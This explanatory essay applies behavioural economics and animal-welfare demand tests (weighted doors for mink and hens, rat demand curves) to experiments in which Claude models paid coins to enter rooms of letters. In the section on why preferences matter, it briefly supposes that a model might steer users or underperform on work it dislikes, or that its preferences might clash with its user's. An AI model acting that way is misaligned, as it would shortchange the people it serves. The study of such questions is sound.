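# Behavioural economics applied to AI agents: reading choices made under prices and access costs

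## Choices, prices and language models: the basic ideas

Economists infer people's preferences from what they buy. Animal welfare scientists do something similar when they put a weighted door in front of a feeding area and see whether the animal still pushes through. Since at least 2024, researchers have run similar tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They attach a price to an option, count how often the model still chooses it, and infer a preference from that.

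*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) describes a virtual environment of rooms, each holding messages for a model to read and answer. In one version, a model had to pay 20 coins to enter a room of messages on subjects it had earlier named as interesting, and 2 coins to enter a room of criticism and put-downs. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, often paid for the more expensive room.

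The natural explanation is that the model preferred those messages strongly enough to pay ten times the price. Other explanations are also possible. The coins had no stated use, so spending them may have meant giving up nothing of value. The model might also have entered that room about as often at any price, or it may have failed to keep track of the prices. Choosing between these explanations takes a few ideas from economics and a rough picture of how a language model makes choices.

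### Preferences, budgets and prices

Suppose Ana buys one hot drink each working day. The café near her office sells coffee at £3 and tea at £1. When a friend asks which she prefers, she says tea, because she is trying to cut down on caffeine, but on Monday she buys coffee.

A preference here means a disposition to choose one thing over another, whether or not any feeling is involved. Ana's answer to her friend is a stated preference, which she reports when asked and which has no consequences. An observer can infer her revealed preference from what she buys. Stated and revealed preferences often differ in people, and they may also differ in language models.

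It is easy to mistake a model's stated preferences for revealed ones. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier study by Gu, Wang and Han (2025), who told models that they controlled a runaway trolley and counted the models' decisions as revealed preferences. No trolley existed, and a model could plausibly tell this, so Wang and colleagues regard those answers as statements about a hypothetical case. In their own experiments, each model had to pick one of two tasks and then start work on it.

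The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 so that the theory of demand could rest on purchases rather than on satisfaction, which nobody could measure. A purchase reveals a preference only over options the buyer could have afforded. If Ana buys coffee when she could have afforded tea, she reveals a preference for coffee. But if she has only £1 and coffee costs more, buying tea doesn't show which drink she prefers. An observer in a real café seldom knows which options a customer could afford or even noticed. Models are easier to study in this respect, because an experimenter who writes the whole menu into a model's instructions knows what the options were.

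Suppose Ana also chooses tea over hot chocolate, and coffee over hot chocolate, whenever she has the choice. An economist can then assign 3 to coffee, 2 to tea and 1 to hot chocolate. These numbers are called utilities, and more preferred options get higher numbers. The numbers 300, 2 and 1 would work equally well, since only the order matters. Utility in this sense summarises Ana's choices and does not measure how much pleasure she gets. Her choices must be consistent, because no set of numbers would fit if she also took hot chocolate over coffee.

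An order does not show how far coffee stands above tea. For that an economist needs something Ana must give up, and the usual thing is money. Let her have a budget of £15 a week. The textbook account, which Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, take as their starting point for models that shop, is that a consumer picks whatever gives the highest utility among the combinations she can afford. With c coffees and t teas, Ana can afford any combination for which

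3c + t ≤ 15.

Five coffees use up Ana's whole £15. Five teas cost £5 and leave £10, enough for lunch out on Friday. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative the chooser gives up, so the opportunity cost of Ana's five coffees is the value of five teas and a Friday lunch.

The price of coffee matters to Ana because she could spend the three pounds on other things. Suppose the café instead gave her more than enough tokens for a week of coffee, which no other shop accepted and which expired on Friday. She would probably drink coffee every day. An observer would learn that she prefers coffee to tea, but almost nothing about what she would give up for it. The coins in the experiment with the rooms look much like these tokens, and Tagliabue and Dung note that they gave the models no reason either to spend or to save.

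Now let the café raise the price of coffee to £3.30. Five coffees would cost £16.50, which is over budget, so Ana buys four and has tea on the fifth day. Economists describe such a response by its price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a one per cent change in price:

elasticity = (change in quantity ÷ original quantity) ÷ (change in price ÷ original price)

For Ana this is −20 per cent (−1 ÷ 5) divided by 10 per cent (0.30 ÷ 3.00), or −2. Economists call demand elastic when the figure, ignoring its sign, is above 1, and inelastic when it is below 1. At zero, the buyer buys the same amount whatever the price.

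Ana's elasticity of −2 depends on her budget and her alternatives as well as her tastes, so it isn't a measure of how much she cares about coffee. She dropped a cup because her money ran out. With £20 a week she might have kept buying five cups, and her elasticity over the same price rise would then have been zero.

The result also depends on the direction of the price change. If the café cuts the price back to £3.00 and Ana returns to five coffees, her purchases rise by 25 per cent on a price fall of about 9 per cent, and the same formula gives −2.75. For large changes, economists therefore often divide the change in quantity by the average of the two quantities, and the change in price by the average of the two prices, which gives about −2.3 in both directions. The discrepancy between the formulas is tolerable for a ten per cent price change but very large for a tenfold one.

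### What behavioural economics added

Ana's ranking depends partly on how the café presents its menu, although the account so far has treated it as fixed before she arrives. This is a finding of behavioural economics, which grew largely out of the psychological experiments of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A 30p discount for customers who bring a cup and a 30p surcharge for those who need one can produce exactly the same bill, but the surcharge tends to change behaviour more because people generally weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Customers also judge prices by comparison, so the £3 coffee starts to look moderate when the café adds an elaborate £5 one, even if hardly anyone orders it.

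Language models show effects of this kind, though not always the same ones as people. Reusens and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, report that loss aversion varies in strength between models and that models are more susceptible than people to nudges, small changes in presentation that steer a choice. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. Moving an investment to another place in the list could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other.

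This makes purchases hard to interpret in practice. A model that keeps entering the expensive room may be entering whichever room is listed first. Tagliabue and Dung guarded against that mistake by reshuffling the rooms at every session, but they did not vary the wording of the price announcement, which could also have affected the model's choices.

### How a language model comes to a choice

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it. Developers usually begin with a system prompt, which sets the model's role and rules for the whole conversation. The model processes text as tokens, short pieces that average about 3.5 English characters for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

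The model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to them. If the prompt asks for a bare "A" or "B", the choice comes down almost entirely to the scores of two tokens. A setting called temperature governs how much the scores count against chance. With two options whose scores are a and b, and a temperature T, the probability of A is

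P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T)).

Say that A scores one point higher than B. At a temperature of 1 the model picks A about 73 per cent of the time. At 0.5 the share rises to 88 per cent, and at 2 it falls to 62. The scores are the same in all three cases, and only the experimenter's setting has changed. (Economists use a formula of the same shape for human buyers, the random utility model, and Buchanan and Foster build their measurements on the match.)

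We should expect nearly any model at an ordinary temperature to choose the expensive room sometimes, so a single choice is weak evidence of anything. Researchers have to repeat the same choice many times and compare rates. Setting the temperature to zero does not entirely remove the need for repetition, since Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even then.

A language model's budget also differs from Ana's because it is primarily a piece of text. Ana's purse empties as she spends, whether or not she keeps count. A model chooses using only the text in its context window, which is the amount of text it can consider at once, input and output together. Anthropic compares this window to a working memory. A past payment therefore affects the model's next choice only if the window still contains some record of it. Tagliabue and Dung's program dealt with this by restating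 the model's economic position at every step.

Training shapes the scores in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model so that its answers suit their purposes, for instance by having people rank sample answers and making the model more likely to produce the higher-ranked kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. An apparent preference may therefore be a by-product of what the raters rewarded. Wang and colleagues think that many of the preferences they found did not arise this way, but they could not test the idea directly because they had no access to the models from before post-training.

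A preference measured while a language model plays one persona may not hold when it plays another, even though the underlying program is the same. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a language model to an author who can write many characters. On their account, the model learns these characters in pre-training, and post-training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users normally meet. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it fits a finding by Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. When they asked a model to play an "evil" persona, its ranking of tasks had a weak negative correlation with the Assistant's.

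An AI agent is a system that acts in the world with limited human oversight. In the simplest arrangement, a program describes the situation and lists the available actions, the model chooses one, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt. In the virtual rooms, the actions included moving to a room, reading a message and waiting. Each step changes the text that the next one depends on, so an agent's twentieth purchase is not an independent repeat of its first. This is one reason to count sessions as well as choices when judging how much evidence there is.

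### Buying for a user and choosing for oneself

Suppose Ana tells a shopping agent to order her a hot drink each day. Its choices can then be judged against what Ana would have wanted. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hands a decision to another, who may know less or have different aims. Reusens and colleagues point out that a language model never observes its user's preferences directly. It works from proxies such as the instruction, earlier conversations, past purchases and whatever demographic details it has.

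Those proxies leave gaps. Ana, for example, did not mention price or caffeine. Buchanan and Foster argue that no principal can spell out her preferences for every decision in advance, so the model's defaults determine the rest. In their investment task, all twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so two users who gave different models the same vague instruction could end up with quite different portfolios. Buchanan and Foster also showed that further training could move one model's attitude to risk close to a chosen target. Developers can therefore at least try to correct an unsuitable default in a model that buys on someone's behalf.

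The same methods can be used to study what a model tends to choose when it is not carrying out someone's request. In that case, there is no outside standard for a right answer. Wang and colleagues offered 20 models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. At matched output lengths, the models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, although no one had asked them to make this distinction.

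They give several reasons to care about a model's preferences. A model might steer conversations towards work it prefers, or put less effort into other work. When it acts as an agent, its preferences might conflict with its user's. And if AI systems can have welfare, their preferences may be relevant to it.

In practice the two inquiries overlap, because a model's own leanings partly determine how it fills the gaps in a user's instruction. One way to separate them is to keep the task the same and vary who benefits, as in a test described in *Social Priors* (2026). The model may be told that a user needs the task done, that a third party will use the result, that no one will read it, or that it is doing the task for its own interest. If a model avoids alphabetising for itself but readily does it when a user needs the list, Ana has less reason to worry about its aversion.

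The word "preference" is easiest to misread where preferences might be linked to welfare. Wang and colleagues use it descriptively and take no position on whether models have experiences. Tagliabue and Dung study welfare explicitly, but they argue only that if models can fare well or badly, stable preferences are a plausible guide to how they are faring. A reader who rejects that condition can still use the measurements as a record of what the models tend to do.

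## Access cost as a measure of how much something is wanted

Captive animals cannot report what they want, so welfare scientists infer it from what the animals do. At first they mostly offered free choices. In the 1960s a British government committee recommended heavy wire for the floors of hens' cages, assuming it would be more comfortable than thin wire. Hens given both kinds chose the thin wire, probably because its finer mesh touched their feet at more points.

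A free choice gives a ranking, as Ana's purchases did, but it does not show how much the animal cares. In the 1970s the researcher B. A. Baldwin let pigs control their lighting with something like an on/off switch, and they kept the lights on for 72 per cent of the time. When the pigs had to hold their snouts in a beam to keep the lights on, the figure fell to 0.5 per cent. The pigs apparently preferred light to darkness, but only weakly.

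An experiment on six capuchin monkeys suggests that lopsided choices don't always reflect a strong preference. The monkeys lifted weights to earn pieces of three foods, and for most of them the three foods were worth about the same amount of lifting. Yet when they chose between the foods in pairs, they took one at least three times as often as the other in 13 of 18 comparisons, and in seven of those they took it every time. Casey, Silberberg and colleagues, in *Defining Reward Value by Cross-Modal Scaling*, explain that choices depend partly on how well one good substitutes for the other. If Ana finds one brand of tea very slightly better than another at the same price, she may buy it every time, because both brands serve the same purpose.

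### Making animals pay

An access cost is what a chooser must do or give up to reach an option, separate from the price of each unit it consumes once there. In 1978 the psychologist Stephen Lea helped bring the economics of demand into animal research by treating the work an animal does for a reward as the reward's price. The zoologist Marian Dawkins applied the idea to farm animals. She had already found, in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977), that hens clearly preferred an outdoor run to a battery cage, and had tried to gauge the strength of this preference by setting the run against food and the company of other hens. She turned to consumer demand theory in *Battery hens name their price* (1983). In *From an animal's point of view* (1990), she proposed using the price an animal will pay to reach or escape a situation as an index of how it feels about that situation. She recommended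 that zoos, farms and laboratories give priority to whatever animals keep paying for as the price rises.

*Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, a 2023 review of farm animal welfare, lists many ways to make a resource harder or less pleasant to reach, including narrow gaps, long corridors, weighted doors, water baths, electric grids, jets of air, and keys that a bird must peck many times for each reward. The weight of door an animal will push means little by itself, so the review recommends comparing what an animal will do for a resource with what it will do for food. In the 1980s, Duncan and Kite found that hens about to lay an egg would push through a weighted door to reach a nest box, and judged their motivation to be about as strong as the motivation to eat after 20 hours without food.

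Researchers still use the method. *Novel behavioral tasks for the measurement of social motivation in mice* (2026) used a small swinging door loaded with tungsten cubes to measure how much weight a mouse would push to reach another mouse.

### What farmed mink paid for

Perhaps the best-known experiment of this kind concerns American mink on fur farms. Wild mink patrol territories one to four kilometres long, use several nests and hunt partly in water. Farmed mink live in wire cages about 90 centimetres long with a single nest box. Opponents of fur farming argue that these cages frustrate the mink, and defenders reply that the mink must have adapted to captivity because they are healthy and breed well.

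Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, tried to measure how much mink wanted different resources by making them work for access. Each of the 16 mink, eight male and eight female, lived in its own farm cage with seven extra compartments attached. One gave access to a pool of water 20 centimetres deep. Five others held a raised platform at the top of a two-metre tunnel, a box of hay that could serve as a second nest, toys to chew, a plastic tunnel, and unfamiliar objects, such as traffic cones, that the researchers changed every day. The seventh was empty. To enter a compartment, a mink had to push through a one-way door, which the researchers weighted with 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25 kilograms, keeping each weight in place for seven days. Equipment recorded the visits around the clock.

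The mink lived in a closed economy, meaning they could get these resources nowhere else. This matters because an animal with free access to a pool in the evening has less reason to work for a swim in the morning.

The pool came first on all four measures the researchers calculated, including the heaviest weight the mink would push to gain access and the total effort they made. Its lead was modest on at least one of them. The mink pushed 17 per cent more weight in total to reach the pool than to reach the hay, according to *Consumer survey*, Milius's news report on the study.

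The researchers then looked for evidence that did not depend on the doors. They shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50 per cent when the mink had no food and by 34 per cent when they had no pool. It did not rise when they lost the hay or the empty compartment. The pool and the hay may have differed because the mink still had the nest box in their home cage but had nowhere else to swim.

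Mason and colleagues found no significant difference between the responses to losing food and losing the pool. With 14 animals and wide margins of error, this is weak evidence that the two responses were equally large. The rise after the animals lost the pool is better supported, and it makes the door-pushing harder to dismiss as a quirk of the apparatus.

*The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science*, a 2017 review, reports that demand experiments consistently find that mink value swimming water highly, but that findings across the scientific literature as a whole are less consistent. The European Food Safety Authority's 2025 opinion, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, lists a lack of open water among the hazards that restrict the movement of farmed mink.

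### From a demand curve to a single number

A demand curve shows how much of something an animal consumes at each price. Researchers usually plot it with logarithmic scales on both axes, because the slope at any point is then the price elasticity. A nearly flat curve means the animal keeps up its consumption as the price rises. *An improved demand curve for analysis of food or drug consumption* (Newman and Ferrario, 2020) cites estimates of price elasticity in people of about −0.4 for cigarettes and −3.8 for soft drinks.

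One elasticity seldom describes a whole curve. Animals tend to consume a steady amount while the price is low and then cut back more and more sharply. Steven Hursh and Alan Silberberg proposed an equation in 2008 that captures this shape, and it became the standard one in experiments where animals work for food or drugs:

ln Q = ln Q₀ + k(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1)

- Q is the quantity the animal consumes.
- C is the cost of one unit, such as the number of lever presses for one pellet.
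- Q₀ is the quantity the animal consumes when the cost is close to zero.
- k sets how far consumption can fall, on the logarithmic scale.
- α sets how quickly consumption falls as the cost rises.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and e is its base, about 2.718.

The formula multiplies the cost, C, by Q₀ so that unit size makes no difference. If an experimenter cuts every pellet in half, the rat will want twice as many and each will cost half as much, so the product Q₀C stays the same.

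An imaginary rat can press a lever for food or for juice. When both are nearly free, it takes 10 portions of food and 20 of juice in a session. In this example, k is 4 for both goods, and α is 0.002 for food and 0.004 for juice. At a cost of five presses, αQ₀C for food is 0.002 × 10 × 5, or 0.1. The bracket is then e^(−0.1) − 1, or about −0.095, and multiplying by k gives −0.38. The rat eats 10 × e^(−0.38), or about 6.8 portions. The rest of the table is calculated the same way.

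| Presses per portion | Portions of food | Total presses for food | Portions of juice | Total presses for juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nearly 0 | 10.0 | nearly 0 | 20.0 | nearly 0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 9 | 14.7 | 15 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 34 | 5.3 | 27 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 48 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 53 | 0.8 | 16 |

The rat takes twice as much juice as food when both are free, but more food than juice by the time each portion requires five presses. An observer who watched only the free condition would miss this reversal.

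As the cost rises, the rat's total work increases as long as each one per cent rise in cost reduces consumption by less than one per cent, and falls once the reduction is more than one per cent. Work therefore peaks where the elasticity is exactly −1, at about 18 presses a portion for food and about 4.5 for juice. At these peaks the rat presses about 54 times for food and 27 times for juice. The ratio is two to one because α for juice is twice α for food, and Q₀ has no effect on it. This is why many researchers use α to compare how much animals want quite different goods, with a smaller α meaning a stronger want.

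Newman and Ferrario have several objections to this practice. Elasticity changes all along the curve, so α, a single number tied to the price at which the animal works hardest, does not measure it, though many papers say it does. The consumption predicted by the equation also never reaches zero, so the imaginary rat would still eat about a fifth of a portion of food at a million presses a portion. Real animals have no minimum level of consumption from which to estimate k, so researchers choose k by rules of thumb. When Newman and Ferrario fitted the equation to one rat's cocaine consumption with values of k from 3 to 6, the largest α was more than three times the smallest. They recommend reporting Q₀ times the price at which total work peaks, which varied by only 16 per cent across the same fits, and they offer an alternative equation that does fall to zero.

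The simplest measure, which needs no equation, is the maximum price paid, or the highest cost at which the animal still goes in. Economists call this the reservation price. Welfare researchers also use consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a buyer would have paid and what she did pay, added up over everything she bought. If Ana would pay £5 for her first coffee of the week, £4 for her second and £3 for her third, and each coffee costs £3, her surplus is £2 + £1 + £0, or £3. On a demand curve, the surplus is the area below the curve and above the price.

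*A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand* (Kirkden, Edwards and Broom, 2003) argues that consumer surplus is a better guide to motivation than price elasticity. Elasticity ignores how much effort the animal had to make to keep up its consumption, and it may not distinguish an animal that defends a level of consumption it values from one that simply gets full.

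In practice, the choice of measure may not matter much. *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough's summary of their four years of work on mink, reports good agreement between maximum price, consumer surplus and two kinds of elasticity. The elasticities did, however, depend partly on the initial cost of access to a resource.

### Why the price is at the door

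An experimenter can easily make a rat work for each pellet. Swimming doesn't come in units like pellets, and making a mink work for each minute in the water would interrupt the swim. With a weighted door, the animal works only to get in and is undisturbed once inside, and equipment can record its visits automatically. Tagliabue and Dung also charged coins for entry to a room.

The drawback is that the chooser can spread the cost of entry over a longer stay. Suppose Ana swims four times a week for half an hour, at £3 a visit. The pool doubles its entry fee to £6, and she starts coming twice a week for an hour. Her visits have halved while the price has doubled, so on logarithmic scales her demand for visits has an elasticity of −1. But she still gets two hours of swimming for £12, so her demand for time in the water has an elasticity of zero.

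Cooper and Mason, in *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals* (2000), report that in several studies animals, too, made longer visits when entry cost more. They also used the resource more intensely during those visits, so even total time understated how much they got from it. A demand curve based on visits or minutes can therefore make an animal look more sensitive to price than it is. Hursh and Silberberg's equation has the same problem here, because its C is the cost of one unit and a visit doesn't provide a fixed amount of the resource.

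Cooper and Mason's solution is to use the maximum price paid. The researcher only needs to know whether the animal entered at each price, not how long it stayed. The drawback is that an animal that enters once a week at the top price gets the same score as one that enters ten times a day. Also, if a mink still pushes through the heaviest door, the researcher knows only that its limit is higher. In the longer mink project, the weights eventually exceeded the animals' average body weight of about two kilograms.

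### What the inference takes for granted

Inferring how much a chooser wants something from the access cost it accepted depends on five premises. These usually hold well enough for people buying coffee that economists can leave them unstated, but they need checking for other choosers.

1. Felt cost: the chooser would avoid the cost if it could get the same thing without it.
2. Other uses: what the chooser spends could have gone towards something else it wants.
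3. Knowledge: the chooser knows what the options are and what each one costs.
4. No rival explanation: nothing except the good itself explains the payment.
5. Stability: the disposition lasts long enough for a researcher to measure it twice.

"Felt" in the first premise refers to what the chooser does and need not imply any experience.

Animals mostly need time to meet the knowledge premise. Mason and colleagues' mink lived with each door weight for a week and could try every compartment as often as they liked. The long-term effects of a choice are harder for an animal to learn. *What do animals want?* (Franks, 2019) describes a study that found no sign that pigs would work to reach a rubber mat, although earlier research had shown that such mats make pigs more comfortable. Franks points out that it is easier to ask a zebrafish whether it wants to eat bloodworms than whether it wants to be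 healthy. An animal may therefore work little for a resource because it does not connect the resource with its benefits.

An animal spends energy and time to reach a resource, and it could usually use them for something else. But the mink had as much food as they wanted, and a well-fed animal with little to do may have energy to spare. Baldwin's pigs gave up more, since a pig with its snout in a beam cannot eat or explore at the same time. One way to check whether energy and time are scarce for the animal is to reduce how much it has to spend and see which resources it keeps working for. Economists call this measure income elasticity. The longer mink project included it, and the results broadly agreed with those from the other measures, which suggests the mink were choosing between uses of something scarce.

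The empty compartment controlled for the possibility that the mink were working for extra space. Thirst is also an unlikely explanation, because the home cages already supplied drinking water and Cooper and Mason report that mink worked harder to reach swimming water than to reach a bowl of water. The researchers could make these comparisons only because they offered alternatives to the pool.

When people choose an expensive product, another possible explanation is that the high price itself made it seem better. Capuchins may not share this tendency. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* describes monkeys that learned that a token bought three pieces of one food but only one piece of another. The higher price did not make them favour the expensive food when they could choose freely.

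A more serious problem is that an animal's wants are not stable. They change with its age, the season and the time of day, but researchers can allow for that by measuring over several weeks. The effect of living conditions is harder to allow for. Franks recounts that experiments in the 1960s found rats would work hard for opioids, which might suggest that opioids belong in a good life for a rat. In the 1970s, researchers found that rats housed with other rats in complex surroundings avoided the drugs. Similarly, pigs and horses in poor welfare may not work for sugar water, which researchers had presumed any animal would find rewarding.

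Measuring the same rats twice in the same bare cages would not have revealed this, because the results would probably have matched. The premise of stability therefore assumes both that a price is repeatable under the same conditions and that it carries over to different ones. The first can be true without the second, so a researcher who reports a price without the conditions claims too much. Franks illustrates this with an imaginary experiment in which crabs avoid a plastic cube dropped into their tank. The researchers could conclude that crabs dislike novelty, or only that crabs in small, barren tanks dislike unnatural objects.

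### Animals that work for food they could have free

Rats sometimes work for food they could get freely, which casts doubt on the premise of felt cost. That premise looks the safest of the five, since an animal seems unlikely to push a heavy door just to push it. In 1963, the psychologist Glen Jensen gave about 200 rats a choice between a bowl of food and a dispenser that released food when they stepped on a pedal. Many rats used the pedal even though the bowl was full, and how much they used it depended on how many presses the dispenser required.

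Some animals work for food even when food is freely available, which researchers call contrafreeloading. They have found it in many species, including mink, according to *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage*, a 2023 study of grey parrots. *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars* (2025) reports that captive grizzly bears spent more time opening boxes of food than eating freely available food. But Delgado, Han and Bain (2021) found that cats preferred the free meal in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, and the pet dogs in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload* (2024) were willing to work for food but did not prefer to.

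One explanation for contrafreeloading, in which animals work for food even though free food is available, is that they are collecting information. Food in nature runs out, so an animal gains by keeping track of other sources even when it has enough to eat. The information primacy model, as this account is called, predicts that hungry animals will contrafreeload less because their need to eat is more urgent. It also fits an experiment on Mongolian gerbils that *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* (2021) describes. The gerbils preferred hard-to-reach food when it was hidden, but took the easy food when they could see both.

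A second explanation is that successful work is rewarding in itself. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* traces this to the psychologist Robert White's competence theory, which holds that animals need to control and change their surroundings. The parrot study similarly interprets contrafreeloading as a sign that the birds need to forage, whether or not they need the food. Both explanations may be true of the same animal.

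A researcher who infers how much an animal wants food from how hard it works for it assumes that the work feels like a cost to the animal and that nothing else explains the effort. If a gerbil digs for information as well as food, the second assumption fails, though digging may still feel like a cost. If a parrot enjoys the work, the first assumption fails, because the work is part of what the parrot wants. A researcher who counts all of that effort as a cost will then overestimate how much the parrot wants the food.

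Franks takes the criticism further, arguing that economics treats effort and learning as things to minimise, while decades of research on contrafreeloading suggest that animals value them. A demand test is also poorly suited to measuring the value of having a choice, because every animal in the test has one. The test itself could improve the life of a caged animal that otherwise makes almost no decisions.

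Enjoyment of pushing doors can't easily explain why the mink in the experiment worked hardest for the pool. Every compartment, including the empty one, had the same kind of door, so that enjoyment should draw them to all seven about equally. It does make the absolute weights they pushed harder to interpret. A mink that pushes 1.25 kilograms may be giving up less than it seems to, and this is especially likely at lighter weights, where the effort might be welcome exercise. A researcher could test this by adding a second, unweighted door to the pool. If the mink switched to it, they preferred to avoid the weight.

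## An experiment that charged language models to enter rooms

Tagliabue and Dung's virtual rooms resemble the mink's compartments, with coins in place of weighted doors. They published the experiment, which they call the Agent Think Tank, in September 2025 and revised the paper in May 2026. They ran it on three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4, the smaller and faster Claude Sonnet 4, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

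Unlike a mink, a language model can answer questions about what it likes, so Tagliabue and Dung began by asking. They then tested whether each model chose the same things in the rooms, and whether it still chose them when they cost more than the alternatives.

### Finding each model's favourite subjects

The researchers repeatedly gave each model three open prompts and counted the subjects it wrote about. One invited the model to talk about anything. The other two asked what it would most like to talk about or work on if it could choose anything or had complete freedom.

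When the models were prompted to select anything, Opus 4 mentioned consciousness 74 times, understanding 66 times and creativity 61 times. Sonnet 4 mentioned consciousness 80 times and experience 55 times. Sonnet 3.7 mentioned AI 78 times, especially what AI could contribute to the world.

These favourites depended somewhat on the question. When invited to talk about anything, Opus 4 often wrote about liminal spaces, tidal pools and glowing sea creatures. Sonnet 3.7's mentions of AI fell from 78 to 39 when the prompt offered complete freedom, which put AI just behind creativity and language. So Sonnet 3.7 had the least settled stated preferences of the three models before it entered any rooms.

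### Four rooms and a price list

Each room held 20 letters. Room A had letters on the model's own favourite subjects, so its contents differed from model to model. Room B had coding problems, room C had repetitive tasks, and room D had criticism and belittling remarks.

The instructions described the model as an AI agent reading letters and included little else. The model could move to a room, look around, read a letter, or wait and think. The program made it answer every letter it read and prompted it for a diary entry every 30 seconds. Sessions lasted 20 minutes for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and 10 minutes for Sonnet 3.7.

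Tagliabue and Dung ran ten sessions for each model in each of three conditions, or 90 sessions in all. The free condition had no coins. In the cost condition, after the model had read four letters, the program gave it 200 coins and announced entry fees of 20 coins for room A, 10 for B, 10 for C and 2 for D. In the reward condition, the model started with no coins, and after it had read four letters the program announced that each entry would earn 2 coins for A, 10 for B, 10 for C and 20 for D. In both the cost and reward conditions, each entry to A left the model 18 coins worse off than an entry to D.

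The table gives averages per session. The last column is the average of the ten sessions' percentages.

| Model | Condition | All letters | Letters from A | Letters from D | Share from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Free | 10.7 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 42% |
| Opus 4 | Cost | 16.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 36% |
| Opus 4 | Reward | 11.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | Free | 17.4 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 55% |
| Sonnet 4 | Cost | 13.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 28% |
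| Sonnet 4 | Reward | 10.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Free | 10.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 26% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Cost | 12.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 27% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Reward | 11.8 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 19% |

One of these averages differs from the paper's. For Opus 4 in the cost condition, Tagliabue and Dung report an average of 4.0 letters from D, but the ten sessions they list add up to 44 letters, an average of 4.4.

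Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured room A when entry was free. In eight of its ten sessions, Opus 4 read more letters there than in any other room. Sonnet 4 began every session there. Sonnet 3.7 spread its reading almost evenly across the rooms.

The effect of the fees is less clear. Tagliabue and Dung describe Opus 4's decline as significant, but its share fell by only six percentage points. The spread between sessions gives a margin of error of about nine points, so the true share may not have fallen at all. Sonnet 4's share fell by 27 points with a margin of about 12, so chance is unlikely to explain that drop.

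Each model chose its first room before the program had mentioned coins, so differences between conditions in that choice give another indication of how much the numbers vary by chance. Opus 4 began in A in nine of its free sessions, eight of its cost sessions and six of its reward sessions.

The totals also include the first four letters of each session, which were read before any prices existed. In Sonnet 4's reward sessions, these are four of about ten letters. If Sonnet 4 favoured A as strongly during those four as it did in the free condition, it read about 2.2 letters from A before the announcement and about 0.3 afterwards. It would then have almost stopped choosing A once the rewards began, even though A's share over the whole session was 25 per cent. In the cost condition, the same calculation gives A about 17 per cent of Sonnet 4's letters after the announcement, compared with 28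 per cent overall, and about 34 per cent of Opus 4's, compared with 36. The assumption may be wrong, since a model new to the setting might look into every room first, but it can be checked against the full session logs, which Tagliabue and Dung have published.

### Loops, lost balances and coins for nothing

Some of the models' behaviour had little to do with letters or prices. In the cost condition, Sonnet 4 frequently misread the list of available actions and stalled after five or ten minutes. Tagliabue and Dung suspect that their own program caused these problems, because it gave the number of letters only at the beginning and kept only the last 100 messages in the model's context, so the number eventually dropped out. Sonnet 4 also tended to settle in one room and write diary entries expressing increasing philosophical satisfaction, which the researchers call a bliss loop.

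Sonnet 3.7 was worse affected. In more than 95 per cent of test runs it stopped exploring after 300 to 400 seconds and reported that it had answered every letter, which is why its sessions were shorter. Tagliabue and Dung tried two fixes but dropped both. A running count of letters read out of 20 made the model finish each room before moving on, and a statement that there were 80 letters in total made it treat 80 as a target. Evidently one line of wording could change how many letters a model read in each room, whatever the letters were about.

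Opus 4 spent much of its time waiting in rooms and hallways without reading, and wrote of a need "to pause and integrate these experiences". It also sometimes visited the criticism deliberately, saying that harsh letters offered insight into its limitations, even though it reported discomfort. Reading a letter in room D is therefore not clear evidence that the model liked the letter or entered because the price was low.

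The models also handled money badly. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins, even though the program had told it that it had plenty. Sonnet 4 failed to account for the fact that one fee let it stay in a room and keep reading. In some sessions it paid to enter room A, left without reading anything, and paid to enter again. Tagliabue and Dung compare these errors with Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop and also struggled to reason about money. Inferring a preference from a price assumes that the chooser correctly accounts for what it is paying, and these models often did not.

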